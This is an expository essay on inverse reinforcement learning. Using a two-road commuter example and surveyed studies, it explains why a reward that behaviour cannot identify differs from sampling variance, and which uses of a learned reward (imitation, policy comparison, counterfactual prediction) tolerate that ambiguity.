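# Why reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is not estimation variance

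## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates, and two ways it can be uncertain

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from a record of what it does. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the inverse problem its usual form in machine learning. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures.

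The usual argument for estimating a reward, which is harder than copying the behaviour, is that the reward can still apply when circumstances change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a slight change in how noisily the world responds to actions, which probably makes a copied behaviour unusable but leaves the reward as it was. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in route choice. It fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes recommended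 using that function were 16 to 24% better on the developers' measure.

### The environment, the reward and the expert

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also defines the environment without the reward, which is useful because one person can have the same reward in several environments. The reward r(s, a) is what the agent gains immediately by taking action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert is the person or system under observation, skilled or not, and a demonstration is one recorded run of the expert's states and actions.

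Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. An expert therefore weighs both an action's immediate reward and the rewards it leads to later, and much of the difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning comes from telling the two apart.

Throughout, the learner knows the transition probabilities. In practice they have to be estimated, but this is routine. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the fraction of times action a in state s led to s′ converges to the true probability as the record grows, provided every state-action pair keeps recurring. Counting how often the expert takes each action in each state recovers the policy in the same way. The record does not include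 the reward, so counting cannot estimate it directly.

To get from behaviour to reward the learner needs a model of how the expert chooses. An expert who always took the best action would, ties aside, do the same thing on every visit to a state. People don't, and a model that gives some of their actual choices probability zero is no use for estimation. The common remedy is the soft-optimal expert, who chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that follow the softmax formula:

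π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and choosing in the same soft-optimal manner from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the action values in state s. If only one action is available, V(s) equals that action's value. λ is the temperature. As λ falls towards zero, the expert's choice approaches always taking the best action, and as λ grows, it approaches choosing uniformly at random.

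Economists and computer scientists derived this formula from different assumptions. In the economists' version, the expert maximises but also responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. If these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the expert's choices look like a softmax to the observer. In the machine-learning version, the expert earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the scales are matched, both versions yield the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from any record which one is true.

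Taking logarithms of the softmax gives the relation that does most of the work in what follows:

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / λ

An observer can estimate the left-hand side, the log-odds of one action against another, by counting. The right-hand side is the difference between two long-run values. Behaviour therefore measures how much better one action is than another in the same state, with immediate reward and future value combined.

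One choice remains, the reward class, meaning the set of reward functions that the learner is allowed to return. The standard class is linear. The learner picks some features φ(s, a), numbers that describe the action and its setting, such as the length of a road or whether it has a toll, and assumes that

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … 

The weights θ are the unknowns. Adding features makes the class larger, and somebody has to decide how large it should be.

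### Bias, variance and overfitting

That decision resembles a common one in statistics. Suppose a test car brakes at a steady 5 metres per second squared. From 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, it needs 10, 40 and 90 metres to stop. An analyst who does not know the formula for stopping distance measures some stops at each of the three speeds. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The analyst can fit either a straight line or a parabola to the results.

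The line has the wrong shape. Even with unlimited measurements, the best-fitting line gives 46.7 metres at the middle speed, which is 6.7 metres too long. This error is called bias, and it remains when the estimate is averaged over all possible samples. The parabola has no bias here, since the true relation is a parabola, but its estimate has a higher variance, meaning that it scatters more from one sample to the next. With a single stop at each speed, the variance of the estimate at the middle speed is 33.3 square metres for the line and 100 for the parabola, because the line uses all three measurements while the parabola uses only the middle one.

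Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. This is 44.4 + 33.3, or about 78, for the line and 100 for the parabola, so the line predicts better even though it is the wrong model. The parabola overfits: it passes exactly through all three measurements, so it follows their noise and predicts worse. With ten stops at each speed, the parabola predicts better, because the variances shrink to a tenth while the line's bias stays the same. The expected squared errors are then about 48 for the line and 10 for the parabola.

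In practice, a richer class needs more data but, if it contains the truth, outperforms a smaller one once there is enough. Rawat and Rust rightly apply this rule to a problem close to inverse reinforcement learning, approximating the value function V by a sum of simple functions. The approximation converges on the true V only if the number of functions and the number of sample points both grow at suitable rates. If the rule carried over to rewards, as seems natural, the bias of a small class would be approximation error, the misfit to behaviour that remains because no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly. The scatter would be estimation variance, the error from a finite sample of demonstrations, which shrinks as more arrive. On this view, anyone with plenty of demonstrations can safely use a rich reward class.

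### Identifiability

A small change to the braking example breaks the rule. Suppose the analyst fits a line through the origin but enters speed twice, once in metres per second and once in kilometres per hour, with a separate coefficient for each. One metre per second is 3.6 kilometres per hour, so the predicted distance at v metres per second is (β₁ + 3.6β₂)v. The coefficients (4, 0) and (0.4, 1) both give 4 metres of braking distance for each metre per second, so they predict the same distance for every stop. Data from more stops can make the estimate of β₁ + 3.6β₂ as precise as the analyst wants, but can't determine β₁ and β₂ separately. A computer program may still return a pair of coefficients, but which pair it returns depends on its starting point or its rule for breaking ties. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) list regression with overlapping variables of this sort among the most common models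 with an identification problem.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions of the data, so that θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. Heckman (2021), in lecture slides on a survey by the econometrician Arthur Lewbel, expresses the same idea by requiring that the population generating the data uniquely determine the parameter. The definition concerns the whole distribution, which an observer would know after watching forever, so it does not depend on sample size.

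Econometricians have long separated the two kinds of uncertainty, a practice that goes back to Tjalling Koopmans. Identification analysis assumes that the distribution of the data is fully known, and in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2025) describes the result as an upper bound on what can be learned from any finite sample. He concludes that more of the same kind of data cannot solve an identification problem, which requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) adds that identification is often the larger of the two difficulties. That judgement comes from economics and policy research, so whether it holds in reward learning has to be worked out for each problem.

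### A commuter and two roads

A small example shows both kinds of uncertainty. Each morning, a commuter leaves home and takes either the left road, which ends at a park, or the right road. An observer records her choice, and each morning is one demonstration.

The reward class has two features. The first equals 1 when she takes the left road, and its weight θ₁ is how much she likes that road. The second equals 1 when she arrives at the park, and its weight θ₂ is how much she likes the park. The right road and its destination have neither feature, so their reward is zero. A morning has only two steps, so there is no need to discount. The temperature is 1.

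Going left brings θ₁ on the way and θ₂ at the end, which makes its long-run value θ₁ + θ₂. Going right is worth 0. By the log-odds relation,

log [π(left) / π(right)] = θ₁ + θ₂

Suppose the true θ is (2, 0), meaning she likes the road and does not care about the park. Then the log-odds of going left are 2, so she goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%.

Suppose another commuter has θ = (1, 1) and likes the road and the park equally, while a third has θ = (0, 2) and cares only for the park. Their log-odds of going left are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 2 = 2, so both go left with the same probability, 88.1%. If the observer has seen k left turns in n independent mornings, the probability of that particular sequence is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ with p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ₁+θ₂)), which depends on the weights only through their sum. Any given record therefore has the same probability under (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0,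 2). Kang states the general result that if two rewards lead to the same policy in the same environment, the data have the same distribution under both, and no estimator that uses those data alone can distinguish them.

The left road always leads to the park, so she never gets one without the other. Raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount therefore doesn't change what she does. An unidentified direction is a change like this, which alters the reward parameters but not the expert's behaviour. Reward ambiguity is the reward error that remains when the expert's behaviour in the available environments is known exactly. This example, with two roads and two weights, has one unidentified direction, but larger problems have more. When the reward may be any function of state and action, Cao and colleagues count one free number for every state.

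### How long the field has known

Cao and colleagues trace the inverse reinforcement learning problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Economists took up similar questions about utility functions during the 1970s. In machine learning, the usual starting point is Russell's three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

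Two years later Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of that set "degeneracy". They offered three algorithms. Two assume that the learner knows the expert's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed runs. Degeneracy was a key issue for all three, so it arises even when there is no sampling error. To choose among the rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This selects a reward but provides no evidence that it is the right one.

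Part of Ng and Russell's result depends on their assumption that the expert is strictly optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so under that assumption, as Amin and Singh note, no experiment or series of experiments can rule it out. A strictly optimal commuter with θ = (2, 0) would go left every morning. Any pair of weights with a positive sum would explain this, and so would (0, 0), which makes both roads equally good. The soft-optimal commuter's occasional right turns reveal the strength of her preference. With zero reward she would go left on half of all mornings, which the record soon contradicts. Because the observer knows the temperature, a frequency of 88.1% is enough to determine that the weights sum to 2. At a temperature of 2, a sum of 4 would produce the same frequency.

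They do not show what the preference is for. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward stays undetermined for a soft-optimal expert too, even when the learner knows the policy perfectly. Econometricians had reached the equivalent result for their own models by 2002. The softmax assumption narrows the possible weights from half the plane to a line, which still includes (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

A real observer knows neither the line nor the 88.1%. After a few weeks, they might have recorded 17 left turns in 20 mornings, for an estimated frequency of 85%, and the next 20 mornings will give a different estimate. That part of the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. Would watching her for 10,000 more mornings help?

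## What the bias-variance account gets right and where it fails

On the bias-variance account, 10,000 more mornings of observation would help, and the observer could estimate by how much. A reward class with too few features misses part of what the expert wants, while one with many fits chance patterns in a short record as if they were preferences. On this account, the observer should therefore start with few features and add more as demonstrations come in.

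This is good advice for a large part of the problem. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) turns it into a procedure that scores each candidate class of rewards and keeps the one with the lowest score. The score is the misfit of the class's best reward to the demonstrations, plus a penalty for the size of the class. Misfit is measured by the slope of the expected reward as the policy changes. If a policy is optimal under some reward, small changes to the policy leave the expected reward unchanged, to a first approximation. The slope should therefore be zero under the right reward, and a steep slope means a poor fit. The penalty reflects how well the rewards in a class can match random noise. It shrinks as 1/√M for M demonstrations, so the procedure favours simple classes when M is small and allows richer ones as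 M grows.

They tested the procedure on a standard control problem, in which an expert steers a system towards a target under a reward that is quadratic in the state and the control. The smallest of five nested reward classes had only linear terms, and the others successively added squares of the state, squares of the control, cubes of the state and cubes of the control. With 1,000 demonstrations, the misfit fell until the class included both sets of squares, which made it the first to contain the true reward. After that the misfit hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising. Averaged over 50 runs, the sum of misfit and penalty was lowest at that class, though in a few runs the procedure chose a smaller one.

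Overfitting also occurs with widely used methods. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a soft-optimal expert, to four demonstrations of an agent moving to a goal at the centre of a plane. The learned reward was high only near the states visited in the demonstrations, so it gave little guidance elsewhere.

### The effective horizon

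Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) offer a more developed theory of overfitting in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They vary the discount factor instead of the features. The expert is strictly optimal and plans with a true discount factor γ₀, while the learner may use a smaller one, γ̂, to fit a reward and plan. A smaller discount factor amounts to planning over a shorter horizon.

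Their Theorem 4.1 limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's when the true reward and γ₀ are the standard for both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in value from any starting state is at most

[2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] · √[ log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ] + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest possible reward. Π is the set of inducible policies, meaning those that some reward in the class makes optimal at discount factor γ̂, and |Π| is its size. The part with the square root is the overfitting term, which grows with |Π| and falls as 1/√N. The rest is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which vanishes when γ̂ equals γ₀.

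Xu and colleagues also prove that Π grows with γ̂, so any policy inducible at a low discount factor is also inducible at a higher one. At γ̂ = 0 they count a single policy, but this holds only if the same action is immediately best in each state under every reward in the class. For γ̂ close to 1, they construct an environment with at least (|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) · |S| inducible policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 100 states and nine actions, that is about 10⁹¹. A short horizon therefore corresponds to the straight line in the braking example, which is stable but too simple, and a long horizon corresponds to the parabola.

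In the proof, more recorded pairs bring the estimated policy closer to the expert's, a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward, and a reward error of ε lowers value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ̂). The second step guarantees only that some reward compatible with the estimated policy is close to the true one. An algorithm returns a single reward, which may be a different member of the compatible set, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the returned reward's error may not follow the bound.

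The rate is also in doubt. The main text gives 1/√N, but the appendix derives the same step with a threshold that grows as √N, so the printed proof does not establish the theorem. The bound is also loose. At γ₀ = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100 R_max, and the bound's term for planning over too short a horizon is already 90 R_max at γ̂ = 0.9. The theorem is better read as an argument about the direction of each effect.

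The experiments are more persuasive. They use four tasks on small grids, with nine actions in every state and a 10% chance of a random move:

| Task | Grid | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | +1 at each of 4 random goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | +1 at each of 6 random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10, 10 objects | +3 or +1 at an object, depending on its colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10, 10 objects | +1, −1 or 0, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

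Xu and colleagues generated ten environments for each task, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and varied the amount of data. For Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, they sampled 20 candidate discount factors below 0.99 each time, fitted a reward with each on 80% of the data, and used the other 20% to pick the candidate whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest states. They also ran the maximum-entropy method, varying the planning horizon up to its true value of 20 steps.

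In all four tasks and at every amount of data, the best discount factor and the best horizon were both below their true values. With limited data, the number of wrong actions generally fell as the discount factor rose, reached a minimum and then climbed steeply, the U-shape that the account predicts. Discount factors chosen using held-out data were almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy. There was also approximation error. The maximum-entropy method made many mistakes at short horizons even with abundant data, because its reward was linear in the features and could not reproduce every action.

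The bias-variance account fits one result less well. As data increased, the best discount factor started high, dropped and then rose again. If scarce data simply called for a small set of policies, it would have started low and risen. Xu and colleagues suggest that a long horizon lets the learner generalise from the few actions it has seen to neighbouring states, and that this benefit outweighs overfitting when data is very scarce. That seems plausible, but it means that less data does not always call for a smaller policy class, even for predicting behaviour.

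All of these results are counts of wrong actions, and none measures the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Xu and colleagues even removed the penalty that the linear-programming method normally uses to choose among equally good rewards, so that it would not obscure the effect of the horizon. This design is reasonable for studying behaviour, but a learned reward could lead to the right action in every case tested and still be far from the true reward.

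### Many rewards at the bottom of the loss

In the braking example, the analyst measured stopping distances and wanted to predict them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst observes actions but wants to infer a reward. A decomposition of prediction error applies to the reward only if predicting actions well requires a good estimate of the reward.

For soft-optimal experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the gap between a reward's expected loss, under a standard loss, and the lowest in the reward class depends only on how closely the behaviour under that reward matches the expert's. They measure this match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour therefore have the same expected loss. For linear reward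 classes, they also prove that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a direction in which the loss is flat.

The commuter's loss is the average, over trips, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the road she chose. With unlimited data the lowest possible loss is 0.365, and every pair of weights that sums to 2 reaches it, even (50, −48). Plotted over the plane of θ₁ and θ₂, the loss is a valley with a level floor. Data from more trips locates the valley more precisely, but the floor stays level.

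Several researchers have concluded that the set of compatible rewards is what should be estimated. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to estimate that set to a given accuracy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of the expert. In the commuter example, the set of compatible rewards is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.

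Qu and colleagues faced a small case of the same problem. If their slope is zero for some set of weights, it is also zero for any positive multiple of them, and when all the weights are zero. They therefore required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This fixed the scale of the weights, which more demonstrations could not have done. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers in reward learning commonly add constraints or assumptions until only one reward fits the data.

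### Two ways to add a weight

The difference is easiest to see by enlarging the same small class in two ways. Suppose the commuter works shifts and makes half of her n trips at night. The observer starts with a class that has only θ₁, her liking for the left road, and considers adding a second weight, either θ₂ (her liking for the park) or θ₃ (an extra liking for the left road at night). In truth θ₁ is 2 and the other two weights are zero, so the original class already contains her reward.

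With θ₁ alone, the estimate is the log-odds of the observed frequency of left turns. Over n trips, that frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.105/n at p = 88.1%. A small change in p there changes the log-odds by 1/0.105 times as much, so the variance of the estimate is about 1/(0.105n), or 9.52/n.

Adding θ₃ splits the record into day and night trips, which increases the variance, as unnecessary features usually do. The estimate of θ₁ now uses only the day trips, which are half the data, so its variance doubles to 19.05/n. The estimate of θ₃ is the log-odds at night minus the log-odds by day, so it has the sampling error of both halves and a variance of 38.1/n. The total squared reward error, summed over the two weights, is 57.1/n, six times as large as before.

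If we add θ₂ instead, the record still lets us estimate only the sum θ₁ + θ₂. A common way to choose a single answer is the smallest-norm estimate, the best-fitting pair with the smallest θ₁² + θ₂², which splits the estimated sum equally. If the estimated sum is 2 + e, where e is the sampling error, the estimate is (1 + e/2, 1 + e/2). The truth is (2, 0), so the squared error is (e/2 − 1)² + (e/2 + 1)² = 2 + e²/2. Since e² averages 9.52/n, the expected squared error is 2 + 4.76/n.

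| Weights in the class | Total squared reward error | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Unlimited trips | Excess prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 9.52/n | 0.095 | 0.00095 | 0 | 0.5/n |
| θ₁ and θ₃ | 57.1/n | 0.571 | 0.0057 | 0 | 1/n |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | 2 + 4.76/n | 2.048 | 2.0005 | 2 | 0.5/n |

The last column gives the average loss per trip above the minimum of 0.365. All the formulas are large-sample approximations, and they are rough at n = 100 because the record contains only about 12 right turns, and a record with no right turns would give an infinite estimate.

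The bias-variance account describes only the column for excess prediction loss, and it describes that column correctly. Adding θ₃ enlarges the set of policies. With θ₁ alone, the commuter must go left equally often by day and by night. With θ₃, the two frequencies can differ, so there are two numbers to estimate instead of one, and the excess loss doubles. Adding θ₂ leaves the set of policies unchanged, because θ₁ alone can produce any frequency that θ₁ + θ₂ can. The class contains more rewards but has no more ways to fit noise, so overfitting does not increase. The part of the reward error that shrinks with n is even smaller than with θ₁ alone, because each weight takes only half of the sampling error.

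The reward error behaves differently. At 100 trips it is 0.571 for the class with θ₃ and 2.048 for the class with θ₂, the largest of the three. Increasing the number of trips to 10,000 cuts the error for θ₃ to a hundredth but cuts the error for θ₂ by only about 2%, which leaves it about 350 times as large. Someone who saw only the errors at 100 trips would miss this difference and might conclude that both classes were too rich for the data.

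A feature like θ₃ can also be worth including. Suppose the commuter does like the left road less after dark, with θ₃ = −1, so she goes left on 88.1% of day trips and 73.1% of night trips. With unlimited data, a model with only θ₁ predicts 80.6% for both, with θ₁ = 1.42. The squared reward error is 0.33 for θ₁ and 1 for the missing θ₃, or 1.33 in total, and adding θ₃ removes all of it. A held-out sample would reveal the problem, because the model's predictions are wrong for both day and night trips.

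No such test can give a reason to include θ₂. If the commuter cared only for the park, with θ = (0, 2), the class with θ₁ alone would still predict every frequency perfectly, but it would estimate θ as (2, 0), a squared error of 8. The zero in the table for θ₁ alone depends on the assumption that she is indifferent to the park, which is true in the example, but her trips provide no evidence for it.

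### Where the constant ends up in the bookkeeping

Squared bias and variance have to account for the whole error, including the constant 2. How they do so depends on a detail unrelated to the commuter.

Suppose the observer fits the two weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the loss. The loss depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Starting from (0, 0), the weights stay equal and converge to the smallest-norm estimate, which is (1, 1) every time with unlimited data. The estimate therefore has no variance, and the bias-variance account treats all of its error as a squared bias of 2.

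Now suppose that the observer starts each fit at random, drawing both weights independently with mean zero and variance σ². A fit that starts at (3, 1) ends at (2, 0), which happens to be correct, while one that starts at (1, 3) ends at (0, 2). Fitting doesn't change the difference between the weights, so the random variation in that difference adds σ² to their total variance, whatever the number of trips. The average over starts is still (1, 1), so the squared bias is still 2, and the total error with unlimited data is 2 + σ². An analyst who reran the program several times would see the estimates scatter and naturally call it variance.

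This is ordinary practice in machine learning. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, split the variance of a network's predictions into one part due to the sample and another due to randomness in the fitting, such as the starting weights. *What causes the test error?* (2020) splits it further, into parts due to label noise, the sample and the starting weights. For linear models with more parameters than examples, Neal and colleagues show that gradient descent leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions that the training inputs do not span, and the scatter of those weights counts as variance.

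The label does little harm in that setting because a new example can add a new direction. With enough varied examples, the inputs span the whole space and the influence of the starting point disappears. But the commuter's ten-thousandth trip covers the same direction as her first. The scatter also doesn't affect predictions for her trips, so anyone who checks only those predictions won't see it.

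Neal and colleagues' better-known challenge to the account is that, in their experiments, bias and variance both fell as networks became wider, so larger classes did not overfit more. That matters for anyone who uses a neural network as a reward class, but this result is also about prediction. Even with no overfitting, (2, 0) and (0, 2) would fit the commuter's behavior equally well.

### Whether the name matters

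The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so its totals are correct whatever an analyst calls the constant. The label still matters because people use the words "bias" and "variance" to decide what to do next, and the usual remedies for both fail to resolve reward ambiguity.

The standard treatment for variance is more data, but 9,900 extra trips reduce the error only from 2.048 to 2.0005. Another standard treatment is to average many fits. With random starts, this removes the σ², but the average is (1, 1), which still has an error of 2. Penalising large weights more heavily does not help either, because the penalty keeps the two weights equal, and (1, 1) is the equal pair closest to (2, 0).

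A richer class, the standard treatment for bias, would not help here because the class already contains (2, 0). A smaller class can bring the error to zero, but only if the observer drops the right weight. Dropping θ₁ instead of θ₂ gives (0, 2), which fits the record equally well but has an error of 8. The observer needs a different kind of information, such as trips made while the left road leads somewhere else, or independent knowledge of how she feels about parks.

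In the 2025 paper on decision theory, Manski questions whether separating sampling error from identification is useful when the aim is to make a decision rather than estimate a parameter. Some decisions do not require identifying the reward. An observer who only wants to predict the commuter's next trip on the same two roads can use (1, 1), (2, 0) or any other pair on the line, and the error of 2 does not affect the prediction.

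## Decide what has to be recovered

A learned reward has uses beyond predicting the commuter's next trip, and ambiguity matters more in those uses. So it helps to write down what the estimate is for before choosing a reward class or collecting more demonstrations.

Skalse and colleagues make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the data source as a function f, which takes a reward and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. The application is another function g, which takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants to compute from it. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for every pair of rewards,

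f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

An application tolerates the ambiguity if any two rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same answer. For the commuter, f returns the probability of going left, which depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so the observer must be able to work out the application's answer from that sum alone. A quantity computed from the policy is at least as ambiguous as the policy, so cleverer processing of the same policy will not reduce the ambiguity.

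Most uses of inverse reinforcement learning have one of four targets: the expert's policy, differences in value between policies in the same environment, the reward itself, or good behaviour in a changed environment.

### Copying the expert and comparing policies

The policy is easy to recover because the demonstrations show it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation is enough to perform well in the environment where the expert acted. The only errors in recovering the policy are estimation variance and approximation error, both of which the bias-variance account covers.

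Two policies can be compared without recovering the reward, even though a policy's value is the discounted reward it collects on average. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), using the logarithm of the expert's policy in place of the reward.

The argument starts from the softmax formula. At a temperature of 1, taking logarithms gives

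log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

So log π equals the true reward, plus the discounted value expected at the next state, minus the value of the current state. If we treat log π as a reward and sum it along a path with the usual discounting, the first step contributes +γV(s₁) and the second contributes −γV(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later step, and the only value term left is −V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Adding a term that cancels like this along any path is called potential shaping.

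Both policies start from the same distribution of states. Replacing r with log π therefore lowers their values by the same unknown amount, and the difference between the values does not change.

This holds for the commuter. She goes left with probability 88.1%, so log π is −0.127 for left and −2.127 for right. Always going left is therefore worth 2 more than always going right, which matches the true values of θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and 0. The observer gets this difference right without knowing whether she likes the road or the park.

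The result holds only if the expert is soft-optimal and the analyst knows the discount factor, which generally cannot be inferred from choices alone. Both policies must also run with the same transition probabilities and discount factor as in the demonstrations, or the terms no longer cancel. Every action must have a probability above some positive minimum in every state, because log π goes to negative infinity as π approaches zero.

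### Confidence intervals without a reward

An analyst who has estimated log π and the transition probabilities can compute the value difference from them. If those estimates come from flexible machine-learning methods, the result can have a bias that is large compared with the sampling error. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate this bias to a first approximation and subtract it. The remaining bias must shrink fast enough as the number of demonstrations n grows, which requires, for instance, that the error in log π fall faster than n^(−1/4). The corrected estimate is then approximately normal around the true value, with a spread proportional to 1/√n, and the usual 95% confidence interval is valid in large samples.

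They tested the method on 300 simulated data sets of each size. With 10,000 demonstrations, the correction cut the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and 97.0% of the intervals contained the true value. When the analyst also had to estimate the policy, the bias fell from 0.064 to 0.009 and coverage was 94.3%. With 2,500 demonstrations, coverage in this harder case was only 90.0%. The uncorrected bias for the fixed policy was larger with 10,000 demonstrations than with 2,500, so the correction is still needed with more data.

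They also reanalysed 731 illness episodes from a 1987 US survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated the effect of a hypothetical ban on seeing a doctor in the first three days. At a discount factor of 0.90, the ban raised discounted reward by an estimated 0.383, with a 95% interval from 0.310 to 0.455. The estimate barely changed at a discount factor of 0.99, where it was 0.409. Rewards for individual actions depended much more on the assumed discount factor. With the reward for working without a visit set to zero, the estimated reward for staying off work without a visit on the first day rose from 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.86 at 0.99.

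Taking away an option appeared to make people better off because the measure counts only the reward r. It leaves out passing influences that the observer cannot see, which may be the reason someone went to the doctor that day. Closing the right road would have the same effect on the commuter. Her average reward would rise from 1.76 to 2, but her value with those influences included would fall from 2.13 to 2. The confidence interval is valid for the difference in r, but that difference does not measure welfare.

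### Predicting the response to a change

Economists often want to predict a counterfactual, meaning how people would respond to a change such as a tax or a new rule. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. In those cases, the counterfactual is identified even though the reward is not.

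Let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in each state, and P_a the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. Choose one action, J, as a reference. For every other action,

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and b_a depends only on choice and transition probabilities, which the analyst can estimate. The data do not constrain r_J, but once r_J is fixed, they determine all the other rewards.

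After a change, the new rewards satisfy the same kind of equation, with a new matrix Ã_a and a new term b̃_a that contains the new choice probabilities. The prediction is unique if r_J drops out. Suppose the change adds a known amount g_a to the rewards for each action. Then

A_a r_J + b_a + g_a = A_a (r_J + g_J) + b̃_a

and A_a r_J cancels. If the change affects only the transition probabilities, the equation is

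A_a r_J + b_a = Ã_a r_J + b̃_a

and r_J cancels for every compatible reward only if Ã_a = A_a, which is a demanding requirement. A change in the discount factor leads to the same requirement.

A toll on the left road is a known addition. If it lowers the commuter's reward by 1 unit, her log-odds of going left become θ₁ + θ₂ − 1 = 1, and she goes left on 73.1% of mornings whichever pair of weights is true. But the analyst must know the amount before estimating the reward. Roadworks that halve her enjoyment of the left road fail this condition, because half of θ₁ is an unknown amount. Her log-odds become θ₁/2 + θ₂, so she goes left 73.1% of the time if the true weights are (2, 0) and 88.1% if they are (0, 2). A subsidy that covers a percentage of firms' entry costs raises the same problem.

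Removing an option gives a unique prediction if the transition probabilities for the remaining options stay the same. Adding one generally does not, unless the new option is a known mixture of existing ones. Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. If every reward doubled, the data would determine how people behaved but not how much they gained. If known amounts were added to the rewards instead, the data would determine both.

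Assumptions about the form of the reward can make more predictions possible. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider rewards in which one part depends in a known way on outside conditions, such as the state of the market. If those conditions vary enough, the data identify that part, and the analyst can predict the response to, say, more volatile demand. Most published predictions about changed transitions rely on assumptions of this kind, so they are only as reliable as the assumed form.

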